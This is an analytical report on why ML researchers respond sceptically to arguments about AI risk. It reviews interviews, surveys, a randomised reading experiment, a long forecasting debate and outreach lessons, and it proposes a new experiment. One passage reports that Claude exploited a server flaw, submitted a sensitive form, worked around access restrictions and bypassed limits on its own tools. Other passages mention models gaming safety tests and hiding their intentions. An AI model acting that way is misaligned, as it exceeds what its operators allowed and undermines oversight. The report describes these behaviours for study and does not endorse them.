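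The case for treating AI risk forecasting as part of ML expertise is that the forecasts usually rest on claims about how ML systems behave. One common argument is that a model trained to pass safety tests might learn to recognise the tests instead of learning to behave safely. Many ML researchers have seen models find unintended ways to score well, and can judge whether the comparison is fair. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, the two sides disagreed more often about causes and forecasts than about values. Kahan and colleagues also apply their theory to scientists who study risks. They argue that experiments on the public provide no evidence about whether identity distorts these scientists' judgments within their own fields, but add that the best evidence would come from testing the scientists themselves.

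The case against professional training protecting judgment about AI risk starts with the lack of feedback. According to the theory that Kahan and colleagues rely on, experts train their perception by checking their successes and failures over many years. A judge, for example, decides many cases, and higher courts correct some of the mistakes. Nobody has received this kind of feedback on AI catastrophes, because none has happened, and it is too early to conclude from their absence that the warnings were wrong. A forecast also depends on matters that ML researchers do not study professionally, such as whether companies will release a system they have doubts about and how governments would react to an early accident.

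Researchers' estimates vary widely, whereas most judges and lawyers agreed about both statutes, but this difference does not settle the matter in favour of the second view. Kahan and colleagues do not expect professionals always to agree, only that disagreements inside the field will not follow people's cultural values. Researchers who are all reasoning impartially about a very hard question could still produce a wide range of estimates.

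Most arguments for AI risk fall partly inside machine learning and partly outside it. Suppose an essay argues that a model hid its intentions during a test, that more capable models will do this more successfully, that companies will release them anyway, and that nobody will be able to stop them in time. An ML researcher's training helps a lot in judging the first claim, somewhat with the second, and little with the third. The fourth depends on both engineering and politics. A researcher who finds a real flaw in the test may feel that they have dealt with the whole essay, when they have used their expertise on only one part of it. A researcher who finds the test convincing can make the same mistake and accept the whole essay.

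ML researchers also differ from the judges in that their skill and their stake come from the same career. The judges' legal training had nothing to do with whether they favoured immigration, so the experiment could set one against the other. Years of building language models teach researchers how models fail, but also give them a reason to hope that the failures are manageable. A career in AI safety may similarly give someone a reason to hope that other people will take the failures seriously. McDiarmid's psychologists are the nearest comparison because they had both training and some personal investment, and the investment made little difference. But they were judging completed experiments with measured results, which are much more like the first claim in the essay than the last.

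An experimenter could give ML researchers the same technical result and the same broader forecast about a dangerous method, and randomly assign whether the method is described as one their own subfield uses or one only another subfield uses. The method would have to be invented, so that researchers had no earlier evidence about its safety. If training protects judgment only inside the field, having a stake in the method should have little effect on how researchers rate the technical result and a larger effect on how they rate the forecast.

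## What ML researchers did when given the arguments

Advocates and other researchers have presented the case for AI risk to ML researchers in interviews, short readings, a public talk and a long debate, and recorded what people said afterwards. Only one of these studies randomly assigned people to different messages, and none was large.

### Ninety-seven interviews

*Interviews* reports Vael Gates's conversations with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two large conferences, and found the other five through recommendations.

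Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes and included two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The interviewer gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, which researchers find hard to express as mathematical goals. The second was that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off or limited, since either would stop them from reaching their goals.

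Opinions on both arguments were split. At some point in the conversation, 55 researchers called the first argument valid and 58 called it invalid. Since 95 gave an answer, at least 18 said both. They may have changed their minds, or accepted one version of the argument and rejected another. The counts are rough because one person classified most of the transcripts and nobody systematically checked the results.

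Some researchers rejected the first argument because they expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or to catch failures in testing before release. Other common reasons were that designers would avoid the kinds of goals that cause trouble, that perfect alignment was unnecessary, and that humans have alignment problems too. Most of these are claims about how engineering works, like many of the premises that divided the podcast guests.

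Five to six months later, the interviewer emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. In their replies, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to take a new action at work. Those are high figures for one conversation, but the question about beliefs was yes-or-no, so the answers don't show which way beliefs changed. A researcher who came away thinking the case for AI risk was weaker than they had assumed would also have answered yes, so the 51% figure does not rule out that the interview backfired for some of them.

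The conversations provide a little indirect evidence of which way researchers' views moved. Thirty researchers said at some point that humanity would never build AI capable of doing all human jobs, but nine of them also estimated when it might happen. The analysts checked four of these nine cases, and in all four the estimate came later in the conversation, so these researchers had probably become less sure that such AI was impossible. Few people who rule it out worry about its risks, so this would be a small step towards concern.

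The interviewer also asked 58 researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything during the conversation, and 24 (41%) said yes. The share for the whole group would probably be lower, because the interviewer tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated. The question also became standard only in later interviews. If all 39 researchers who weren't asked had said no, the share would be 25%. Frustrated interviewees are also the most likely to have experienced reactance, so the 41% figure is least informative about the people most relevant to this report.

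People who reported a change of mind on the day were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (correlation .49 among 50 people). Researchers' sympathy for the two arguments did not predict a lasting effect. If those who rejected the arguments had shut out what they heard, they should have reported fewer lasting effects. With so few people, however, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

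The main weakness of this evidence is that it is all self-reported. There was also no comparison group of researchers who had a conversation about something else. People who enjoyed the interview may have wanted to be kind about it, or may have credited it with changes that came from news of AI's rapid progress in 2022.

### Agreeing without acting

Far fewer of the interviewed researchers changed what they did, with about 12 (15%) taking a new action. Gates reports that 13 of the 55 researchers who answered a question about working on alignment were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more first, or would need a more specific research question or better incentives. None of the researchers who took a new action had expressed interest in working on alignment during the interview, but with numbers this small, that would happen by chance roughly one time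 in ten.

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes the same gap between agreeing and acting. As a master's and then a PhD student in Tübingen, Hobbhahn discussed AI safety with 100 to 200 academics, mostly PhD students, in private chats, talks and poster sessions. Most were more open to the subject than Hobbhahn had expected. But even those who agreed that the problem was serious and knew how they could contribute rarely changed what they worked on. Many were more interested in making their existing topic sound like safety research.

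PhD students who accepted the argument had a practical reason not to switch to AI safety. Those who wanted to stay in academia had to publish, and they knew that AI safety was a small field that other academics might not take seriously. A student who accepts the whole argument and then finishes a thesis on robotics may just want a job afterwards. Hobbhahn's account is based on recollection and gives no counts, but it fits what the interviewees said about incentives.

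### A short reading

Field (2025) ran the one randomised experiment, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people with research or professional experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and roughly a tenth were AI safety researchers.

Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read one of four short texts, and rated the statements again. Three were warnings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell about alignment, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mainly about other technologies, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI that didn't mention human-level AI or extinction.

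Before the reading, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Afterwards, answers shifted slightly towards more concern, but the change was not statistically significant. Responses to very different texts, including the *WIRED* article, were also similar, so the slight change may have come from answering the same questions twice.

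Field suggests that participants held to two robust worldviews, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent, and that they may have been defensive. The experiment was too small to show this. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes,

*d* ≈ √(16 ÷ 22) ≈ 0.85

so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations between two texts. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, this is a full point on the five-point scale. For comparison, the open conversation with a chatbot about basic income moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. If one of the warnings had worked that well, a simple comparison with the *WIRED* article would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting it.

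Ratings from before the reading make the test more sensitive. If people's first and second ratings had a correlation of .8, for example, the detectable difference would fall to about 0.5 standard deviations, which is still larger than the chatbot's effect. The test could also miss a backfire effect below this limit. The 24 people who dropped out before finishing the reading could also bias the results. If a warning annoyed some of them into closing the survey, the remaining answers would make the warning look more persuasive than it was.

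Field also found that the least concerned participants knew the least about AI safety. For instance, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same means, such as preserving themselves. Field infers that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

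Reading about AI risk may make researchers worry more, but people who worry about a risk also have more reason to read about it. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −.23. The few safety researchers in the sample could account for a good part of that correlation, because they knew the vocabulary well and were much more worried than everyone else.

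### An evening talk

If unfamiliarity keeps people from accepting the arguments, those who are new to them should change their minds most when they hear them. This happened at the Harvard event in March 2026, where Kestin and Soares asked the audience to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before and after the event. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject beforehand.

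| Prior exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

"Expert level" here describes how much someone had heard or read about the arguments for AI risk, and a person could choose it without knowing any machine learning. Only eight of the 89 people were faculty or academic researchers in any subject, and 35 were retired or worked outside both academia and science. Unlike ML researchers who receive an unsolicited essay, the audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

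The pattern in the table is what one would expect from people who respond sensibly to arguments. Someone who knows an argument well has already taken it into account, so hearing it again gives them little reason to change their estimate. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and Kestin then spent about 35 minutes drawing out the case and raising counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. For listeners who already knew Soares's case, the counterarguments may have been the only new part of the evening, which would be a good reason to lower an estimate. Kestin and Soares offer a similar interpretation, but the survey cannot test it because it included only two such people and had no control group.

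The order of the questions could also have produced some of the pattern, because people described their prior exposure only after the event. Someone who had just heard several unfamiliar arguments might have realised how little they had known and chosen "a little", so the people who learned most would tend to be in the top row.

### Two months of debate

A short reading or a single evening may be too little to change a considered view. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a much longer exchange, which the Forecasting Research Institute organised in April and May 2023. The institute paid 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to discuss AI risk over eight weeks.

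Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events a year or two ahead, rather than ML researchers. The other two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. Most of the sceptics attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk specialists as well. Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100.

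| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had taken AI more seriously since the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one other corrected a typing error. There was no control group, so the four decreases among sceptics are not evidence of backfire.

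The sceptics' median rose by only 0.02 percentage points, which makes them look far more stubborn than the other side. Bayes' rule gives a different impression. The concerned group's median went from odds of 1 to 3 to odds of 1 to 4, as if they had seen evidence with a strength of 1.33 against a catastrophe. The sceptics' median moved as if they had seen evidence with a strength of 1.2 in favour of one, which is not much less. To get from 0.10% to the other side's starting point of 25%, they would have needed evidence with a strength of

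(1/3) ÷ (1/999) = 333

Few arguments are that strong. A sceptic who thought the case for AI risk strong enough to multiply the odds by five would have moved only from 0.10% to 0.5%.

Misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap. In a survey at the end, participants listed the other side's best arguments much as that side did. Both groups knew, for example, that the sceptics thought killing every human would be very hard and gave little weight to theories without real examples, and that the concerned group thought alignment was a difficult technical problem and that competition would make companies careless. Relations were mostly good. Seven of the 11 sceptics said they were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned, six were satisfied and three were not.

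The two sides also agreed about more than their headline estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider range of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. They disagreed more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The typical concerned participant said 2045 and the typical sceptic said 2450.

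Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to broader assumptions about the world, not just AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and expected people to fare badly once something more intelligent appeared. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

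Members of both groups expected to learn a lot about the risk from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence, though a wish to fit in could also explain it.

Other scientific opponents who work together rarely convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes researchers with rival theories who collaborated to resolve their disputes but seldom abandoned their original theories. When asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

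Most of the superforecasters changed their views little after 80 hours of argument, even though they had no careers in machine learning to protect. People can therefore show this kind of resistance without a professional stake in AI. The superforecasters may have had another identity to protect, as level-headed people who do not fall for dramatic predictions, but the debate did not test for that.

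### Tone, content and messenger

Academics took Hobbhahn less seriously when he opened a conversation with human extinction than when he opened with a technical problem, which also interested them more. One such problem was how to understand or control a system whose inner workings nobody can read.

Hobbhahn also stopped trying to convince people and started explaining why some researchers worry. Hobbhahn writes that listeners who feel someone is trying to convince them may react as they would to a person selling a fake Gucci bag, whereas an explanation leaves them free to draw their own conclusions. That reaction sounds a lot like reactance. But Hobbhahn also gained experience and seniority during these years, and AI systems improved, so the change in approach may not be why the conversations got easier.

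The technical opening also makes a smaller claim, since a researcher can agree that neural networks are hard to control without accepting that they might kill everyone. Hobbhahn compares academics' dislike of talk about extinction to doubting a claim that overuse of fertiliser will end civilisation because one can't see how it would. Such doubt is reasonable when an argument is missing a step, and the way to address it is to supply that step.

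In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) compared several introductions to AI risk. They recruited 28 researchers from a random selection of authors at three leading ML conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each text or talk, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

The researchers most liked a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, an ML researcher. A recorded talk by Gates and an article by the ML researcher Sam Bowman came next, ahead of pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. The researchers tended not to like the essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, whom committed advocates often recommend. In their comments, they asked for empirical evidence and material by AI researchers, and complained about philosophy, speculation and a focus on existential risk or fear.

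Readers who commented on the results pointed out that liking a text is different from being persuaded by it. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. One reader noted that an article that didn't discuss AI risk at all could have ranked first. The ranking may partly reflect how little ML researchers had to accept in each text.

Gates's talk does not fit that explanation, because it dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout and still ranked near the top. Nor does it fit the idea that ML researchers listen only to other ML researchers, since Gates is not an AI researcher. However, the talk was about interviews with researchers much like the audience, so it could address their objections. The 28 raters also probably knew that Gates was running the survey and had yet to pay them, which may have raised the talk's ranking, although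 they seemed happy to criticise. One commenter proposed repeating the study with the authors' names swapped, which would show how much the author's identity matters when the content stays the same.

Participants in Field's experiment had similar complaints about their readings. One wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Two objected to predicting the future of AI by extending a trend on a graph. Another was instead angry that the United States was restricting AI development while enemy nations overtook it. Field published only a selection of these comments, so they do not show how common each complaint was.

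Hobbhahn found postdocs and professors the quickest to dismiss AI safety and suggests three possible reasons: their status depends on their current research, they had much more experience than Hobbhahn, and they had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. This impression comes from a handful of conversations, and some professors were intrigued. The 97 interviews showed, if anything, the opposite pattern. Researchers who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index, a measure of a scientist's publications and citations, and researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic (a correlation of .37 among 67 people). But the analysts made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so some of these links may be due to chance.

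Politics may also affect which arguments researchers respond to. An academic who replied to Hobbhahn had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members, and said that those on the left often responded better to arguments about biased algorithms and unemployment, and libertarians to arguments about censorship. Conservatives were often surprisingly open to arguments about extinction. This is one person's impression, but it would be easy to test by varying only the example in a message.

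### Examples from current systems

In 2022, some interviewees who did not want to work on alignment told Gates that they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. A year later, the sceptical forecasters found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but expected to change their estimates if AI systems showed dangerous abilities.

Developers now report systems doing things their designers did not intend. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by the company's AI model, Claude, some of it on websites of US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits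 on one of its own tools. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier in the year.

Refusals from 2022 are therefore a poor guide to what the same people would say today. A researcher who asked for examples then might now accept these, since Claude was pursuing tasks in ways its designers did not want, as the first of the two interview arguments predicts. Or they might reply that a wrongly submitted form is an ordinary software fault that engineers found and will fix. None of the four behaviours involves a system resisting shutdown, the subject of the second argument.

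The forecasters had agreed on a more demanding test, which was whether independent evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Both sides considered this one of the most informative questions, but Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues calculated that the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. In an example they invented, a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of some alarming discovery by 2030 at 20%. The sceptic's estimate of the risk rises to about 3.4% if the discovery happens and falls to about 0.4% if it does not. An advocate who puts the risk at 25% could easily mistake the rise to 3.4% for a refusal to look at the evidence, although the sceptic's estimate would have more than tripled.

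## What each explanation predicts for ML researchers

An advocate whose arguments meet with hostility might explain it like this:

1. Pressing the case for AI risk leaves researchers less concerned than silence would.
2. This happens because the message threatens their freedom or identity, whatever the quality of the case.
3. A gentler message, or a messenger from within the field, would therefore do better.

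Beliefs like these may already affect what advocates do. Arkose, a non-profit that held one-to-one calls with ML professionals from December 2023 to June 2025, closed because it could not raise money. Funders gave it little feedback, but it guessed that some feared poor outreach would make senior researchers less interested in AI safety. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists reasons people have given for not trying to do so, including that convincing AI professors of the risk is practically impossible and that calling for slower progress would betray friendly researchers who build AI. Grace, lead author of the surveys of AI researchers, disputes both.

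### Does pressing the case lower concern?

No study has shown that outreach backfires among ML researchers. In Field's experiment, the small and non-significant shift was towards more concern, and large experiments on the public have mostly found that people move towards the arguments they read. The findings that come closest to supporting a backfire effect are that insults slightly hardened some attitudes (Velez and Liu) and that two of ten self-described experts lowered their estimates after a talk (Kestin and Soares).

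Arkose's calls seem to be evidence against backfire, but only among people willing to take one. Arkose spoke to 311 professionals, for 37 minutes on average, and 52% of them gave feedback straight afterwards. Of those, 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 41% of everyone who had a call, even if nobody else became more involved. Only 2.3% of the people Arkose emailed responded. Anyone the email annoyed was unlikely to book a call, so these figures would not show backfire among the other 97.7%.

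### Is a threat the cause?

Researchers who remain unconvinced often have beliefs about AI that would justify their lack of concern. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Before the reading, 42% of participants agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Only 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI.

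Such beliefs could be rationalisations, but some can be tested. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. Someone who was unworried in 2024 purely because AGI seemed distant should probably be more worried now. Following up with the same people would show how many of them are more worried.

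If a threat to their livelihood makes researchers dismissive, people in industry might be more dismissive than academics. On a five-point scale, Field's industry participants agreed slightly more that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27), but they also disagreed more strongly that safety work often wastes time (1.86 against 2.29). Fewer than 20 participants were from industry, and both differences are only a little larger than one standard error, so neither is reliable.

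A career can also affect what people do without distorting what they believe. One commenter on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* pointed out that someone with selfish goals might rationally keep working on AI even if the risk is high. Another said it was risky to assume that the arguments are right and only the framing needs work, and suggested finding out why knowledgeable researchers have different priorities.

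### Would a gentler message do better?

A gentler message can work better than a forceful one even if neither backfires. The invented figures below are researchers' average estimates of the risk after a forceful message, a gentle one or none.

| Invented case | No message | Forceful message | Gentle message | Does forcefulness backfire? | Is gentle better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 6% | 8% | No | Yes |
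| B | 5% | 3% | 6% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 5% | 3% | 3% | Yes | No |

For an advocate who wants to raise concern and has only a forceful message, sending it is better than silence in case A but worse in case B. Case C could arise if the conclusion itself threatens researchers, since a polite tone would not change the conclusion.

Evidence from the general public favours something like case A, at least for a message that is forceful without being insulting. In reactance experiments, forceful wording usually makes a message somewhat less persuasive, but nothing suggests that it usually makes the message worse than no message at all.

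Evidence from ML researchers is more limited. Field's participants responded most favourably to the excerpt by Stuart Russell, but the texts differed in author, tone and argument all at once. The ranking by Gates and Burns has the same problem. Their participants also received the texts in a set order, and a difficult talk early on may affect how a researcher judges everything after it. The top two scores were also close. Participants' average rating for how much they liked each text was 5.7 out of 7 for Jacob Steinhardt's posts and 5.4 for Gates's talk, and one commenter calculated that this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.29).

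Even if a gentle message from an ML researcher clearly persuaded more readers than other messages, that would not prove that the others fail because they feel threatening. The researcher may know which objections to answer, and readers may reasonably trust a researcher more on technical points.

### Six explanations compared

The table lists each explanation's predictions. Backfire is an outcome, so its row is based on Nyhan and Reifler's mechanism, in which people argue back. "M" marks predictions that some data from ML researchers bear on, and "L" marks those extrapolated from lay samples. Unmarked predictions follow from the explanation itself and have no direct evidence.

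| Explanation | Beliefs, compared with silence | Does tone matter? | Does a demand matter? | Does career stake matter? | Does the messenger matter? | Does new evidence help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backfire | Fall (M) | No | No | No | No (L) | No, it makes things worse (L) |
| Hostile wording | Rise less, or fall (L) | Yes (L) | No | No | No | Yes, if civil (L) |
| Reactance | Rise less, or fall (L) | Yes, if controlling (L) | Yes (M) | Only if a choice is under threat | Yes, authorities do worse (L) | Not if the pressure remains |
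| Identity protection | Rise too little (L) | Little | No | Yes (M) | Yes, insiders do better (M) | Less than it should (L) |
| Weak arguments | Barely move, or fall (M) | No | No | No | Yes, experts' weak arguments do worse (L) | Yes (M) |
| Unfamiliarity | Rise on first hearing (M) | No | No | No | No | Yes, but a basic explanation may be enough |

All the M entries rest on weak data. The entries on beliefs rest on Field's experiment and the 97 interviews. The entry on demands rests on the NeurIPS impact statements, which most authors wrote even though they could easily opt out. The entry on career stake rests on Field's small industry group and conflicting impressions of senior academics, and the one on the messenger rests on the ranking by Gates and Burns. The entry on new evidence reflects only what researchers said would persuade them. The judges who ruled impartially on two ambiguous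 laws are not evidence about ML researchers, but they are a reason to doubt that professional identity always distorts professional judgment.

An advocate who knows only that a talk changed few minds cannot tell most of these explanations apart, because four of them fit a small rise. The other columns are more useful. If adding "you should stop this research" to an otherwise identical essay makes it less persuasive, reactance is a better explanation than unfamiliarity. If a solid new experiment persuades people who were not persuaded by a thought experiment, the original argument was probably too weak for them.

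Several explanations can be true at once. A researcher might find the argument weak, never have heard its best version, and resent being told to change jobs.

### What people who do outreach think went wrong

A common explanation for failed outreach, that most researchers have never heard the case for AI risk in detail, probably fits fewer researchers than it used to. Of the researchers Gates interviewed in early 2022, 76% had heard of AI safety in some form but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. In Field's later survey, 33% had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name, and 47% knew it well or fairly well. Field's sample included safety researchers, but that probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

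In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn found that many academics took "AI safety" to mean fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. Most worried much more about people misusing AI than about unintended behaviour, although after some discussion they usually agreed that unintended behaviour was less far-fetched than it had first seemed. PhD students and postdocs tended not to take blog posts seriously but did take papers seriously, even ones that had not been peer reviewed.

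Safety researchers' publishing habits may therefore have kept their arguments from the people they wanted to reach. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how the community built its own channels for sharing knowledge outside the usual academic ones. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says in the article that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers.

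Some data support the idea that unfamiliarity keeps people unconcerned. Only 15% of Field's participants who knew scalable oversight well agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, an analysis of Gates's interviews, reports that people who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were somewhat more sympathetic to the arguments. It also found a possible sign that the interviews had more lasting effects on people new to the subject.

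The Harvard audience fit this pattern less well. Before the event, people who knew little about the arguments were about as worried as those who knew a lot. But they had all chosen to attend a talk on extinction, so people who were both unfamiliar with the arguments and unconcerned may have stayed away.

O’Donovan and colleagues point out that scientists and policymakers have often attributed public mistrust of technology to misunderstanding, an explanation that social research has found to be flawed. Advocates who assume that sceptical researchers just need to read more may be making the same mistake.

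The AI safety research organisation FAR.AI published a more self-critical set of diagnoses in *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024). McLean interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes their movement had made. Nine said it relied too much on theoretical arguments. Eight said it was too insular, whether because it dismissed AI ethics researchers, kept away from academia, ignored the social sciences or used off-putting jargon. Six criticised its messaging. These are minimum figures, because McLean did not raise every subject with everyone.

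The complaint about theory is especially relevant because the ML researchers in Gates and Burns's study also wanted more empirical evidence and less philosophy. More than half of a group of safety experts share that wish, so a threatened identity seems an unlikely explanation for it. Evan Hubinger, one of the experts, defended the older theoretical work by arguing that no highly capable general-purpose models existed to experiment on. He may be right, but a researcher who found the theory unconvincing at the time could still have been judging the available evidence fairly.

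The experts disagreed about tone. Four thought some advocates push views that are too extreme or weird, but David Krueger thought the movement was too afraid of sensational language such as "AI might take over", which he thought gets attention and makes the concern clear. Both views could be right for different audiences, since a phrase that gets a policymaker's attention might make an ML researcher stop reading.

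McLean's sample was small, and everyone in it took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, although several experts criticised its work. The interviews show what some insiders regret, which may differ from what put ML researchers off.

Grace gives more weight to status. Grace has had little trouble discussing AI risk with strangers. Grace's "weak guess" is that immovable sceptics are concentrated in intellectual circles near the advocates, especially on Twitter, where people compete for intellectual status. This would fit identity-protective cognition, but people in those circles have also heard the arguments most often, so they may just have made up their minds.

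### The same theory applied to advocates

Safety advocates also have careers, colleagues and reputations that depend on what they believe, so if professional identity can make an ML researcher dismiss alarming evidence, it can also make an advocate dismiss reassuring evidence. An advocate who concluded that the risk was small might have to change jobs and disappoint friends, much as a researcher might after concluding that it was large.

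Some of the FAR.AI experts made this kind of criticism of their own side. Holly Elmore accused safety researchers of motivated reasoning in concluding that the best way to save the world was technical work they enjoyed. Four experts thought people in the movement deferred too much to a few leaders. Three thought the movement was too close to the leading AI companies, whose safety researchers may have an interest in their employer's success.

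Hobbhahn noticed being less willing to engage with people's questions and criticism when trying to convince them, because that approach assumed Hobbhahn was right. An advocate who sees a conversation as an attempt to overcome defensiveness may also stop listening for good objections.

Unfamiliarity can affect both sides too. Field found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about empirical machine learning than others did. Sceptics who are told they are unconcerned because they have not read about alignment can reply that advocates are concerned because they have not trained enough models, and neither correlation shows who is right.

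None of this means that advocates are biased. In the two-month debate, six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates, which people determined to protect an identity would be unlikely to do. But advocates who reject a psychological explanation of their own views need better evidence than someone's rejection of their argument before they apply that explanation to the other person's views.

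An explanation that counts every objection as defensiveness cannot be refuted. An advocate could read anger as a sign of threat, silence as avoidance, and a calm, detailed reply as skilful rationalisation. But if a defensive researcher and one who has found a real flaw are equally likely to object, an objection is not evidence of defensiveness.

The explanation would lose support if, for example, researchers found as much fault with a paper that threatened another subfield as with one that threatened their own. The same test would work on safety researchers, with a paper that suggests their subfield is unnecessary.

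### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experimenter could test the main explanations together by sending ML researchers eight versions of one essay, all with the same argument and evidence. The versions would cover every combination of three choices. The tone would be civil or insulting. The essay would either only make the case for AI risk or also tell readers to stop making models more capable. The named author would be an ML researcher or an advocate from outside the field. A control group would read an unrelated article.

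Everyone would then estimate the risk, say how angry they felt and whether the text had tried to take away a choice, and decide whether to open a technical paper on the subject. If readers of every version gave higher estimates than the control group, the text would not have backfired on average. If the demand lowered estimates and made readers more likely to say the text had tried to take away a choice, that would support reactance. If responses differed between the two names, that would show that the messenger matters, but not whether the reason is identity or reasonable trust.

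The effects could be as small as those of forceful wording in the reactance experiments. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, or about 2.3 percentage points on the risk estimate, takes

16 ÷ 0.1² = 1,600 people per group

Two groups of that size already need 3,200 people, more than the 2,778 who answered the 2023 survey of AI authors.

Crossing the three choices requires fewer participants because the same people can be used to test all three. With 3,200 readers, 400 for each version, the experimenter can compare the 1,600 who read a civil essay with the 1,600 who read an insulting one, then regroup them to test the demand and the messenger. A control group of 1,600 brings the total to 4,800. At the response rate O'Donovan and colleagues achieved, this would take about 112,000 invitations, enough to reach two thirds of the 165,226 authors they identified.

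Even then, with 400 readers, a single version would have to differ from the control group by about 0.16 standard deviations to be reliably detectable, so the study could miss a small backfire effect from the harshest version. Testing whether insults do more harm when they come with a demand would take about 12,800 readers, if that extra harm were also 0.1 standard deviations.

If the experimenter also collected estimates a few weeks beforehand, and the two sets of estimates correlated at .8, about 1,730 participants would be enough. That would take roughly 40,000 invitations, plus extra to replace people who drop out between the two surveys.

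The experimenter could also vary the evidence without recruiting more participants. Half the essays would describe a documented failure of a current model, and half would make the same point with a thought experiment. If the essays describing a documented failure were much more persuasive, that would suggest that weak evidence had been a bigger obstacle than tone.

Putting a false name on an essay would deceive readers, but an ML researcher and an outside advocate could write it together and let the experimenter show each reader only one of their names. Researchers also talk to one another, so news that someone was sending insults to 1,600 of them would spread quickly and could damage the advocates' reputation, whatever the experiment found.

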